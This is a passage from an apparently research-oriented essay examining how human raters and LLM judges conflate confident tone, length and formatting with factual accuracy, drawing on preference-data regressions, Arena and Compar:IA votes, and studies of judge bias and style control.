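Real scorers can be noisy in this way. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and damaged each one in four steps. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from 4 July to 5 August 1776 and then to 1781, and the last version said the United States won its independence from Spain. Asking a language model to judge factuality tracked the damage less well than splitting an answer into claims and checking each one against a reference answer. Go and colleagues'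 method was closer to the weaker one, since they asked for a single number and supplied no reference.

A small scorer can be far noisier than the one in our example. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had one model write pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and the other to violate it, and then had Qwen2.5-7B judge each answer separately. Qwen2.5-7B gave the better verdict to the answer meant to satisfy the criterion in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and to the other answer in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both the same verdict. If every answer satisfied or violated its criterion as intended, the verdicts have a squared correlation of only about 0.04 with the truth, compared with 0.6 in our example. The criteria weren't limited to factuality, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so these results aren't an estimate for current scorers.

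### A scorer with the raters' shortcut

Random errors in the scores have no connection with tone. The more serious problem is a scorer that also takes confidence for accuracy. Suppose its factuality score is F + 0.5A. We can substitute this into the raters' formula, using F = score − 0.5A:

0.8F + 1.0A = 0.8(score − 0.5A) + 1.0A = 0.8 × score + 0.6A

The fitted weights are 0.8 on factuality and 0.6 on assertiveness, so factuality now appears to matter more. If the score is F + 1.25A, the same substitution gives a weight of 0.8 on factuality and zero on assertiveness. The fitted weights then show no sign of the shortcut, even though the researcher measured assertiveness perfectly and included it in the regression. In general, a score of F + kA leaves a weight of 1.0 − 0.8k on assertiveness. With k = 2, that weight is −0.6, so raters who reward assertiveness appear to dislike it.

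The shortcut vanishes at 1.25 because that is the ratio of 0.5 to 0.4 in the raters' perception, which makes F + 1.25A the same as perceived factuality on a different scale. Raters choose the answer they perceive as more factual and otherwise ignore tone, so the error comes from calling the perceived attribute "factuality".

The score still favors confident errors. In the earlier pair, the first answer is one standard deviation less factual and one standard deviation more assertive than the second. Its lead on the score is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, so its predicted chance of being chosen is 55%, exactly as before. A developer who trained an assistant on this score would reward confident falsehoods while believing they were rewarding accuracy.

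Checking the scorer against ordinary human ratings could make this worse. If the people who rate factuality use the same shortcut as the people who choose between answers, the scorer with k = 1.25 will agree with them best. Only testing it on answers that someone has independently checked for accuracy would expose the problem.

A scorer can also have a shortcut that raters lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models favoured padded answers and people didn't. Suppose raters give factuality a weight of 0.8 and are indifferent to length, while the score is F plus half the lead in length. The regression then gives length a weight of −0.4 to cancel the scorer's bias, so raters seem to dislike long answers.

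These are the fitted weights for the same raters in each case, with a correlation of 0.3 between real factuality and assertiveness. Because researchers usually standardise the scores before fitting, the last column gives the factuality weight after that step:

| What the researcher uses | Factuality weight | Assertiveness weight | Factuality weight, standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measures of both | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
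| Factuality only | 1.10 | not included | 1.10 |
| Noisy factuality score (reliability 0.6) | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Score of F + 0.5A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Score of F + 1.25A | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.46 |

Standardising makes the raters in the last case look even better, with a weight of 1.46 on factuality and zero on tone. Adding the random error from the third row to the score of F + 1.25A would make some of the shortcut reappear, with unstandardised weights of 0.46 and 0.52. A scorer that becomes less noisy but keeps its bias would therefore hide more of the shortcut.

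### How scorers respond to confidence and hedging

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured how tone affects judgements of accuracy by adding phrases of certainty or doubt to factual answers that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Five language models then judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with added certainty and 73.7% with added doubt. It also accepted fewer of the incorrect answers when they contained a hedge (11.4%, against 17.9% without one).

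On average, GPT-4o was about 69 percentage points less likely to accept a false answer than a true one, and 17 points less likely to accept a hedged answer than an unhedged one. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the drops were 38 points for falsehood and 46 for hedging, so its verdicts depended more on hedging than on correctness. The ratios between these effects aren't directly comparable with k, which is in standard deviations, but they suggest that both mild and severe leaks are realistic.

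The size and even the direction of the bias vary. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the same correct answers when they were hedged (88.5% against 86.5%), and GPT-4o's penalty for hedging fell to 6.6 points on correct answers from another system. Added certainty also tended to lower acceptance a little, so the bias is mainly against hedging rather than in favour of emphasis. Our example simplifies this by using a single assertiveness scale.

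The people who did the same task were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%), although only nine took part. They didn't share the view, which a strict judge might take, that an answer beginning "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" isn't fully committed. They had the reference answer, so they didn't need to judge by tone. Ordinary raters usually have no reference answer, and neither did the scorers that Go and colleagues used.

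A standard correction for imperfect scorers doesn't remove this kind of bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores using a judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the average score is 0.3 + 0.6 × the true accuracy, so we can solve for the accuracy. But a single pair of rates can't be right for both plain and hedged answers. At GPT-4o's rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would score about 78% if it answered plainly and 61% if it hedged. After applying the same correction to both scores, the model would still look less accurate when it hedged.

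How much a judge favours assertiveness depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how far the judges' decisions shifted towards it. With the baseline prompt, the shift was 4–11 percentage points. One alternative prompting method raised it to 8–14 points, and another reduced it to 2 or less. The study suggests that judges give an assertive tone too much credit on criteria such as fluency and authority. Two researchers using the same model and preference data could therefore publish different assertiveness weights if they worded their scoring prompts differently.

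Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested a wider range of cues on seven language models that scored answers from 1 to 10. They changed the tone, added citations, or attributed the answer to GPT-4 or GPT-2, without changing the facts. Many of these changes had no effect on the score. Among those that did, unflattering cues lowered scores more than flattering cues raised them, much as hedging hurts an answer more than emphasis helps it. Human evaluators confirmed that the changes in length and tone had not altered the quality of the answers.

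Two other comparisons suggest the same, though neither concerns accuracy. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models that assessed job interviews gave confident answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, though an employer might reasonably want confidence. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose the better answer in each of 27,734 pairs that people had already compared. All three models favoured answers that focused on concrete, measurable things over those that embraced uncertainty, while people favoured the reverse. If this preference also affects the models' factuality scores, the models may penalise doubt more than human raters do.

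### What better scorers fix

Stronger models are less susceptible to surface cues. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a harmless stock phrase as padding and measured how much it biased each judge. The bias was 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped far less. Five votes instead of one raised Qwen's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Qwen tended to repeat its mistakes, and voting removes random error but not consistent bias.

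Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on pairs of answers, one correct and the other a copy with a planted flaw. They also tested versions with more formal wording and versions in which padding doubled the flawed answer's length. Most judges scored above 90% on most conditions, including the tests of style and length. A good current judge can therefore identify the correct answer despite formal wording and padding when the error is reasonably clear.

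The judges differed again on 245 items that at least one of them had got wrong. On these items, the gap between the best and worst judges was 74 points for the length test and 80 points for factual errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, but its accuracy was only 59.2% when the flaw was a missing qualification. An answer without a necessary qualification often sounds more confident than the correct one. Across the seven judges, those better at spotting false facts tended to be worse at spotting omissions (rank correlation −0.86). Li and colleagues selected these items for their difficulty, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary answers, but a scorer that catches wrong dates may still reward this kind of overconfidence.

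The effect of layout is harder to assess. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) shows a judge the same true answer twice, once in plain text and once with a bullet point in front, and asks which is more faithful to the facts. Any consistent preference must be a bias, but it may not be about bullets. The test always presents the two versions in the same order, so a judge that favours the first answer would get a misleading style score. The measured preference also depends on the length of the answer. ArmoRM's strong preference for bold text doesn't settle the matter either, because Zhang and colleagues measured it in the overall reward rather than in a factuality score.

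Comparing two scorers is a useful check, but they may share a bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 answers that Jev, a specialised grading model, had confidently graded differently from the human labels. Three language models made the same error as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, against the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about many of these answers, which may explain part of the overlap but doesn't explain the shared errors on answers where the raters were unanimous.

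Go and colleagues published two columns of weights, one for each scoring model, and the factuality weights are similar in both. This similarity makes random error in one model a less likely explanation for the result, but both models could have given higher factuality scores to the same confidently stated errors.

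## What published weights say about accuracy and style

Go and colleagues' factuality weight comes from a single dataset and two old scorers. Other researchers have since fitted similar models to different votes, with different scorers and controls. Sharma and colleagues, who ran the experiment on common misconceptions, also fitted a regression to HH-RLHF. Fradkin, Si and Zervas modelled votes on Arena in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent studied votes on Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government, in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), but they had no measure of accuracy.

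| Study | Choices | Attribute scorer | Held constant | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | 20,000 from HH-RLHF | GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5 | the other 13 inputs | third-largest weight | small positive weight on length, tone not measured |
| Sharma and colleagues | 15,000 from HH-RLHF | GPT-4 | the other 22 features | positive | assertiveness among the strongest predictors |
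| Fradkin and colleagues | 115,396 from Arena | GLM 5.2 for accuracy, gpt-oss-20b for tone, simple counts for the rest | model, type of prompt, 13 style features | largest effect | longer answers win more, assertive and tentative wording slightly less |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | 127,092 from Compar:IA | counts and formulas | model, 13 style features | not measured | bold text and varied vocabulary win more |

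All three studies that measured accuracy found that it helps an answer win. Their results differ on assertiveness, which seems to help in HH-RLHF and hurt slightly on Arena.

### Agreement and assertiveness in HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which excludes the red-teaming comparisons. For each pair of answers, GPT-4 labeled which one had more of each feature or marked a tie. The regression used these labels (+1, −1 or 0) to predict the worker's choice. For truthfulness, GPT-4 labeled which answer was more "objectively correct", without a reference answer. For assertiveness, the criterion was whether an answer was written in "confident, commanding, or forceful ways" that might lack nuance.

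When two answers differ in only one feature, having that feature moves an answer's chance of winning from 50% to at most about 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had one of the largest effects, and truthfulness also helped. The study shows its estimates in a chart and prints no figure for assertiveness. The effect of assertiveness can't be much more than six points, the largest effect the study reports. It is unlikely to be far below that, because assertiveness predicted choices better than agreement did in some of the sensitivity checks. Agreement also had an advantage in the ranking because its effect combines two features, one for views the user stated and one for views the user implied.

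The regression used a strong prior that each effect is close to zero. Like a lasso penalty, this shrinks the estimates toward zero, so the real associations are probably somewhat larger than six points.

The weight on agreement could have causes other than a liking for flattery. The workers who compared the answers had also written the conversations, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs matched the rater's own. Someone who wants the truth will favour an answer that agrees with what they already believe. The feature also covers preferences, and an answer that gives a vegetarian recipe is better when the user asked for one.

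*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found similar tendencies in a different set of conversations, comparing the preferences of people with those of 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own stance, and clearly disliked it when a model admitted its limits. Advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo put more weight on correctness. People may have been less sensitive to errors because they noticed fewer of them. Their dislike of admitted limits is understandable, because a model that says it can't do something usually hasn't given the user what they asked for.

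### How much accuracy counts on Arena

Fradkin and colleagues analysed English-language votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. GLM 5.2, a language model, scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 after seeing only the prompt and the answer. The choice model then gives each answer a value, V, measured in log-odds:

V = Σ β_k x_k + δ_m − β_A × L(s)

The x_k are style features such as length and bold text, and δ_m is a separate effect for each of the 105 language models. L(s) is the loss from having an accuracy score of s instead of 10. The average user's accuracy weight, β_A, is set to 1. If a voter doesn't reject both answers, the chance of choosing A over B is σ(V_A − V_B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. (The full version also has a small effect for the answer's position on the screen and lets the weights vary with the prompt.)

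The loss doesn't have to be a straight line, which avoids one of the problems with a simple weighted sum. The first three columns below come from the study, and the last follows from the formula when both answers have the same style and come from the same model:

| Accuracy score | Share of answers | Loss | Chance that a perfect answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 16% | 0.13 | 53% |
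| 8 | 9% | 0.24 | 56% |
| 7 | 4% | 0.29 | 57% |
| 6 | 5% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 4% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 1% | 5.2 | over 99% |

A score of 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and the average voter chooses a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. That voter chooses an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, because the difference in loss is 1.3 − 0.29, or about 1.0. The lowest scores are for answers that are fundamentally wrong or made up. One answer scored 0 contained an invented timestamp and a claim to have watched a video.

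Length has a weight of 0.39, so an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time against an equally accurate one. Judging from the spread of lengths in the data, such an answer is roughly three times as long. The advantage from length is enough to outweigh a small error. If the longer answer scores 7 for accuracy and the shorter one is perfect, the longer one has a net advantage of 0.39 − 0.29 = 0.10 and wins about 52% of the time. If it scores 3, it wins only 29% of the time.

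Fradkin and colleagues call accuracy the most valued attribute. To compare it with length, we can weight each loss in the table by how common its score is. The standard deviation of the loss is then about 0.8, roughly twice the 0.39 weight on length, which supports their claim. But most of that variation comes from the roughly 12% of answers that scored 0, 1 or 2. Among the rest, the standard deviation is only about 0.3, slightly less than the weight on length. Accuracy therefore matters most mainly because voters reject very bad answers, and length matters about as much when both answers are reasonably good.

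*DecipherPref* (Hu et al., 2023) found a similar asymmetry in human judgements of other machine-written text. The qualities people liked most differed between tasks and genres, but those they liked least were fairly consistent: too little text, too much material off the main point, and made-up facts.

The loss from inaccuracy also depends on the prompt. Some prompts tend to have long, heavily formatted winning answers, and a one-standard-deviation move towards this type of prompt multiplies the loss by 0.58. A perfect answer then beats one scored 7 only 54% of the time. Errors may be harder to find in long, formatted answers, or these prompts may depend less on facts, and the votes are consistent with both explanations.

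### Voters who seem to ignore accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight at all, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. These estimates come from a model that treats every vote as independent, rather than following individual voters, and finds the spread of tastes that best fits the votes as a whole. It assumes that the accuracy weight follows a bell curve, with negative values set to zero.

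Other assumptions fit the data about as well or better. If the weight can be negative, the fit is just as good, and 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A version with three groups of users fits better still:

- 35% have a weight near zero
- 48% have about a fifth of the average weight
- 17% have 5.3 times the average weight

If the loss curve keeps the same shape, a voter in the last group would choose a perfect answer over one scored 7 about 82% of the time, while a voter in the middle group would do so 51% of the time. About one voter in six would then account for most of the average weight on accuracy.

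These may not be fixed groups of people. Fradkin and colleagues say they can't separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's tastes between votes. The 17% could be people who care intensely about accuracy, or votes in which someone happened to know the answer or test the code. Someone who wants true answers but can't judge a particular answer will look like someone who doesn't care about accuracy. Some voters may also have asked for a poem or a story, which GLM 5.2 scored on consistency and following the instructions because there were no facts to check.

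Few people vote often enough to settle this. Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, found only 115 users with at least 25 votes among the 13,383 in an earlier Arena release. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) faces a related problem in testing whether one score per model can explain Arena votes. Differences between voters could explain some of the departures from the single-score rule, but Arena's data can't separate their effect from that of similarity between the two answers in a vote.

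Users' tastes in style also vary widely. A table raises an answer's average chance of winning to 54%, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without one. Emojis have a small positive weight on average, but 46% of users dislike them. Users agree much more about length, and only 9% prefer shorter answers.

### Why voters can value accuracy and still miss errors

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, paid raters missed most factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy has the largest effect on Arena votes, and that assertive and tentative wording both have small negative weights (−0.05 and −0.10). On average, an assertive answer wins about 49% of the time against one without such wording, and a tentative answer wins 47.5%. Both studies' results can be true, even though they seem to conflict.

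One reason is that the people and questions differed. Hosking and colleagues' raters judged answers to other people's requests and had little time to check them. Arena visitors ask their own questions, so they may know something about the subject or be able to test the answer. About 13% of the classified prompts were about coding and 7% about mathematics. Voting is also optional, so a visitor who can't tell which answer is better may leave without voting.

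The loss curve would also look like this if voters missed most minor errors. Suppose three in ten voters notice the flaw in an answer scored 7 and choose the perfect answer 73% of the time, while the other seven choose at random. The perfect answer then wins 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 50%, or 57% of the time, the same as in the study. The result would also be 57% if all ten voters noticed the flaw but barely minded it. The steep losses at the bottom of the scale show that voters reject many terrible answers, which is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' findings.

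Scoring errors could also flatten the curve. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of the answers, it agreed with GLM 5.2 about 81% of the time on whether an answer was in the low, middle or high range. But it kept only 46% of GLM 5.2's middle-range answers in the middle range and moved 37% to the high range. If many answers scored 5 are in fact nearly perfect, voters will appear more tolerant of moderate errors than they are.

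The weights on tone are harder to interpret, partly because the two studies measured different things. Hosking and colleagues had people rate how assertive each answer was. Fradkin and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, a language model, mark assertive and tentative wording as present or absent, and it found assertive wording in 47% of answers. A label this broad can't separate mildly confident answers from very confident ones.

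Each language model's separate effect could also absorb some of the reward for tone. If one model always sounds confident and voters like that, their preference raises the model's δ_m rather than the assertiveness weight. Fradkin and colleagues don't report how much this matters for tone, but Zilinskas and colleagues tested it for other features. One standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning when they left out separate model effects, and 11% higher odds when they included them.

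If GLM 5.2 gives assertive answers too much credit, the accuracy score could hide a reward for tone, as in the earlier worked example. Fradkin and colleagues told GLM 5.2 to ignore tone, and its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.8 had no significant relation to length, tables or emojis. That is somewhat reassuring about those features, but comparing the two models wouldn't reveal a bias towards confident wording that they share. The small negative weight is therefore weak evidence that voters ignore confidence when they judge accuracy.

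The average also hides disagreement between voters. The weight on assertive wording has a standard deviation of 0.41 across voters. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 45% of voters favour assertive wording and about 37% favour tentative wording.

Despite these differences, the results on tone partly agree with Zhou and colleagues' work on hedging. On Arena, answers that are neither assertive nor tentative do best, followed by assertive and then tentative ones. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested ranked plain, emphatic and hedged openings in the same order, though with much larger gaps. In HH-RLHF, assertiveness helps, which matches this order less closely. But Sharma and colleagues compared whole answers, so a plain answer could count as the more assertive one when the alternative hedged.

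### Why style weights differ between studies

Fradkin and colleagues' weight of 0.39 on length corresponds to 48% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation. In Zilinskas and colleagues' full model, the figure is 8%. The gap may exist because the two studies measured length differently, which is a simpler explanation than French voters caring less about it. Fradkin and colleagues used the logarithm of length, so going from 100 to 200 words counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in length, which treats the second change as ten times larger. When they separated the shorter answers from the longer ones, extra length went with 45% higher odds among the short answers, close to the 48% from Arena, and 6% higher odds among the long ones.

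Their model also included the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer, so its effect is hard to separate from that of length. They suggest a better measure of vocabulary, which calculates the ratio within a moving window of 50 words and is nearly unrelated to length. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with 17% higher odds of winning. Few voters are likely to count different words, so the measure may reflect something else, such as more specific content.

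The weights for other formatting features depended heavily on which features were included with them. Considered alone, headers went with 22% higher odds of winning a vote, but only 9% after the researchers added bold text, lists, emojis and code blocks. Adding the other formatting features also reduced the figure for bold text, from 27% to 19%. On the slightly smaller set of votes with complete data, adding length and language features reduced the figure for bold text from 20% to 11%.

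Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full model, it was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3% when they voted after several. The association for vocabulary variety changed much less, from 16% to 14%. This is consistent with people relying on layout for a first impression and paying less attention to it as they read more. However, users choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different questions or habits.

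A weight on formatting may also reflect real quality, because better models may organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their model rankings with seven tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding. Adjusting the rankings for formatting slightly lowered their correlation with all seven tests, from 0.717 to 0.703 on the broadest. Each change was small enough to be chance, but these results do not suggest that the adjustment made the rankings a better measure of ability.

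### How much of the choice remains unexplained

Sharma and colleagues' 23 features predicted 71.3% of workers' choices in a held-out set of 1,000 comparisons. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset reached about 72%. The difference is well within the sampling error, so a short list of named features can predict choices about as well as a large neural network. Movva and colleagues' features fell further short of a reward model.

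Votes on the public voting sites are harder to predict. Zilinskas and colleagues' model predicted 63.5% of votes correctly from which models had written the answers and how the answers were formatted, and 64.2% with all thirteen style features. The researchers fitted the model to these same votes, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

Fradkin and colleagues report their model's fit as a log-likelihood, which we can convert into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual outcome of a vote (the first answer, the second, or neither). The model counts a tie as half a vote for each answer. On 12,921 held-out votes, always predicting the overall vote shares would give about 36%. Adding only which language models wrote the answers raises this to 37%, and the full model, which includes accuracy, style and differences between users, reaches 40%. The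 model is still missing most of what decides an individual vote, even if accuracy is the most valued attribute in it.

Some of the remaining error comes from disagreement among raters that no list of attributes could predict. Bai and colleagues found that workers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. Suppose two workers agree equally often, and for every pair of answers the same share p of workers would choose the more popular one. Two workers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 63% when p is about 75%. Even a perfect model of the workers' preferences would therefore predict only about 75% of individual choices, or fewer if some pairs are more divisive. The limit for the public HH-RLHF data may be a little higher, because Anthropic left out the closest calls, but 71.3% is probably not far below it.

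We can't make the same calculation for Arena, where each prompt receives only one vote. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of what their model treats as random may come from features they didn't measure or preferences they didn't model. If a voter noticed an error that GLM 5.2 missed, the error's effect on the vote would be counted as random.

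## Ways to separate shortcuts from values

A weight on length or tone may come from a shortcut, a taste or a real benefit to the reader, and we can't tell which from votes alone. In the worked example, a rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy and one who spots every error but likes a confident tone both have a weight of 1.0 on assertiveness. A method that separates shortcuts from values should give different results for these two people, but several popular methods give the same result for both.

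### Taking style out of a ranking

Arena uses a method called *style control*. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes how it adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k z_k)

Here β is a model's score, z_k is the difference between the two answers on style feature k, and γ_k is the weight on that feature. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. It then standardises the result.

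The method needs only the votes and the text of the answers. It produces a weight for each feature and a ranking that estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. LMSYS fitted it with different sets of terms:

| Feature | All four terms | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| length | 0.249 | not included | 0.267 |
| lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | not included |
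| headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | not included |
| bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | not included |

Being one standard deviation longer than its rival raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The formatting weights shrink by roughly half to three quarters once the model includes length, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Controlling for style also changed the ranking. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

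Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who used the same method in *RSI Arena*. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's model led the best of the ten by 1,182 to 1,161 without style control, and by 1,095 to 1,094 with it. The original lead was equivalent to winning only 53% of votes, and it could have been chance because there were just 795 votes across eleven models.

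The style weights in that study were unstable. Bold text had a weight of 0.223 in the first round of voting and −0.007 in the second. One model also gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's model between rounds while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, even though the ratings controlled for length. The longer answers may have been better in ways a word count can't capture, or people may reject very short answers more strongly than a single length term can represent.

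A later version of style control added emojis and emotional tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me". Those users asked for a harsh tone, so a ranking that removes the effect of tone leaves out part of the answer's quality.

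Anyone who uses the controlled ranking as a measure of quality therefore assumes that style has no value of its own. LMSYS also points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The length term may then absorb some of the credit for the better reasoning. For our two raters, style control removes the 1.0 on assertiveness from both, which corrects a mistake for one and discards a preference for the other.

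Removing a feature's effect is easier to justify for some features than for others. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that when the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to control for each effect. Removing the position effect is easy to justify because nobody values an answer for being on the left. The company effect is less clear, since a user may reasonably want a conversation to continue in the same manner. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time, which users care about but which is unrelated to what an answer says.

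Arena doesn't apply style control everywhere. In August 2025, it went back to a default ranking without style control on its web-search leaderboard, because style had different effects there. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for all thirteen style features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48. The adjusted ranking didn't match tests of ability any better, so they recommend publishing both rankings. That seems statistically right to me, because the gap between the rankings measures how much style affects them but doesn't settle whether style should count.

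### Changing one cue at a time

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials. One way to do this is with edited pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in one cue, such as tone. If raters consistently prefer one version, that cue must explain the preference. The method assumes that the edit changed nothing else, which is rarely true when a language model does the editing.

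*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) developed a correction for imperfect edits. Like *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, it compares an answer's first rewrite, which switches an attribute, with a second rewrite that switches it back. Any change a language model makes whenever it rewrites something then appears in both rewrites and cancels out. *RATE* studied reward models, but human raters could judge the same pairs.

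Researchers tested the double-rewrite estimate on a question with a known answer. They took film reviews, added typos to the ones that started with a vowel, and estimated how much starting with a vowel affects a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and, without being asked, also fixed the typos. The score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

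For several leading reward models, double rewriting also gave much smaller effects for real attributes (length, complexity and helpfulness) than simply comparing answers with and without each attribute. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from such simple comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* still found that reward models favoured padding, so the result may depend on what the rewrite adds.

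Double rewriting assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for tone. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make a negative film review positive, it changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but left the reviewer's mark of 2 in place. The rewrite changed the tone by changing the claim, and a second rewrite would reverse the claim again.

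Confidence raises the same difficulty. If an editor deletes "in most adults" from a statement about a drug's safety, the statement sounds surer but may become false. Making edits in both directions doesn't cancel this effect, because the more confident version has fewer qualifications either way. An editor can reduce the problem by changing only phrases such as "I think" or "certainly" and having someone check the claims afterwards. But even "I think" can be informative if the model uses it mostly when it is likely to be wrong.

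To tell our two raters apart, even with perfect pairs, a researcher has to ask which answer seems more accurate as well as which one they prefer. Their choices alone are not enough, because when two answers are equally factual and one is a standard deviation more assertive, both raters pick the assertive one 73% of the time. Asked about accuracy, the rater who takes confidence for accuracy will tend to name the assertive answer, while the one who just likes the tone will see no difference in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on long explanations is informative because participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

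### Having experts check the facts

Edited pairs measure how a cue affects perception, but they don't show how many real errors raters miss. To find that out, someone has to check the facts in the answers, as Hosking and colleagues did for a sample of theirs. Comparing the raters' judgements of accuracy with the checkers' labels gives the share of errors that raters miss and how that share varies with tone. In the worked example, this would reveal the 0.4 and 0.5 in the first rater's perception. The method assumes that the checkers are right and that a confident tone doesn't sway them too.

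Expert labels don't always separate shortcuts from values. A researcher can use them in place of an attribute scorer's factuality scores, which removes the scorer's bias from the regression, but raters who miss errors will still appear to care less about truth than they do. A developer can have experts instead of ordinary raters choose the better answers, but the weights will then describe the experts' preferences. A doctor may catch more medical errors than a patient and may also dislike simplifications that the patient needs, so a difference between their weights reflects both knowledge and taste.

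Checking also becomes less efficient as models improve. If one answer in five contains an error, 300 checked answers contain about 60 errors, enough to estimate to within about 10–13 percentage points what share of errors raters catch. If only one answer in fifty contains an error, 300 answers contain about six.

Wu and Aji avoided this problem by showing answers with deliberate flaws to crowdworkers, experts and language models. With planted errors, researchers can create as many test cases as they want and know in advance where the errors are. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones models make on their own.

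### Giving raters more time and help

Another approach is to help raters catch errors before they choose. If their choices change, the difference shows how much the original weights depended on errors they had missed. This works only if the help makes raters more accurate.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its accuracy was 75%. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also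 received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants ended up right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. On average, the research moved them towards the correct answer, but when GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after researching it.

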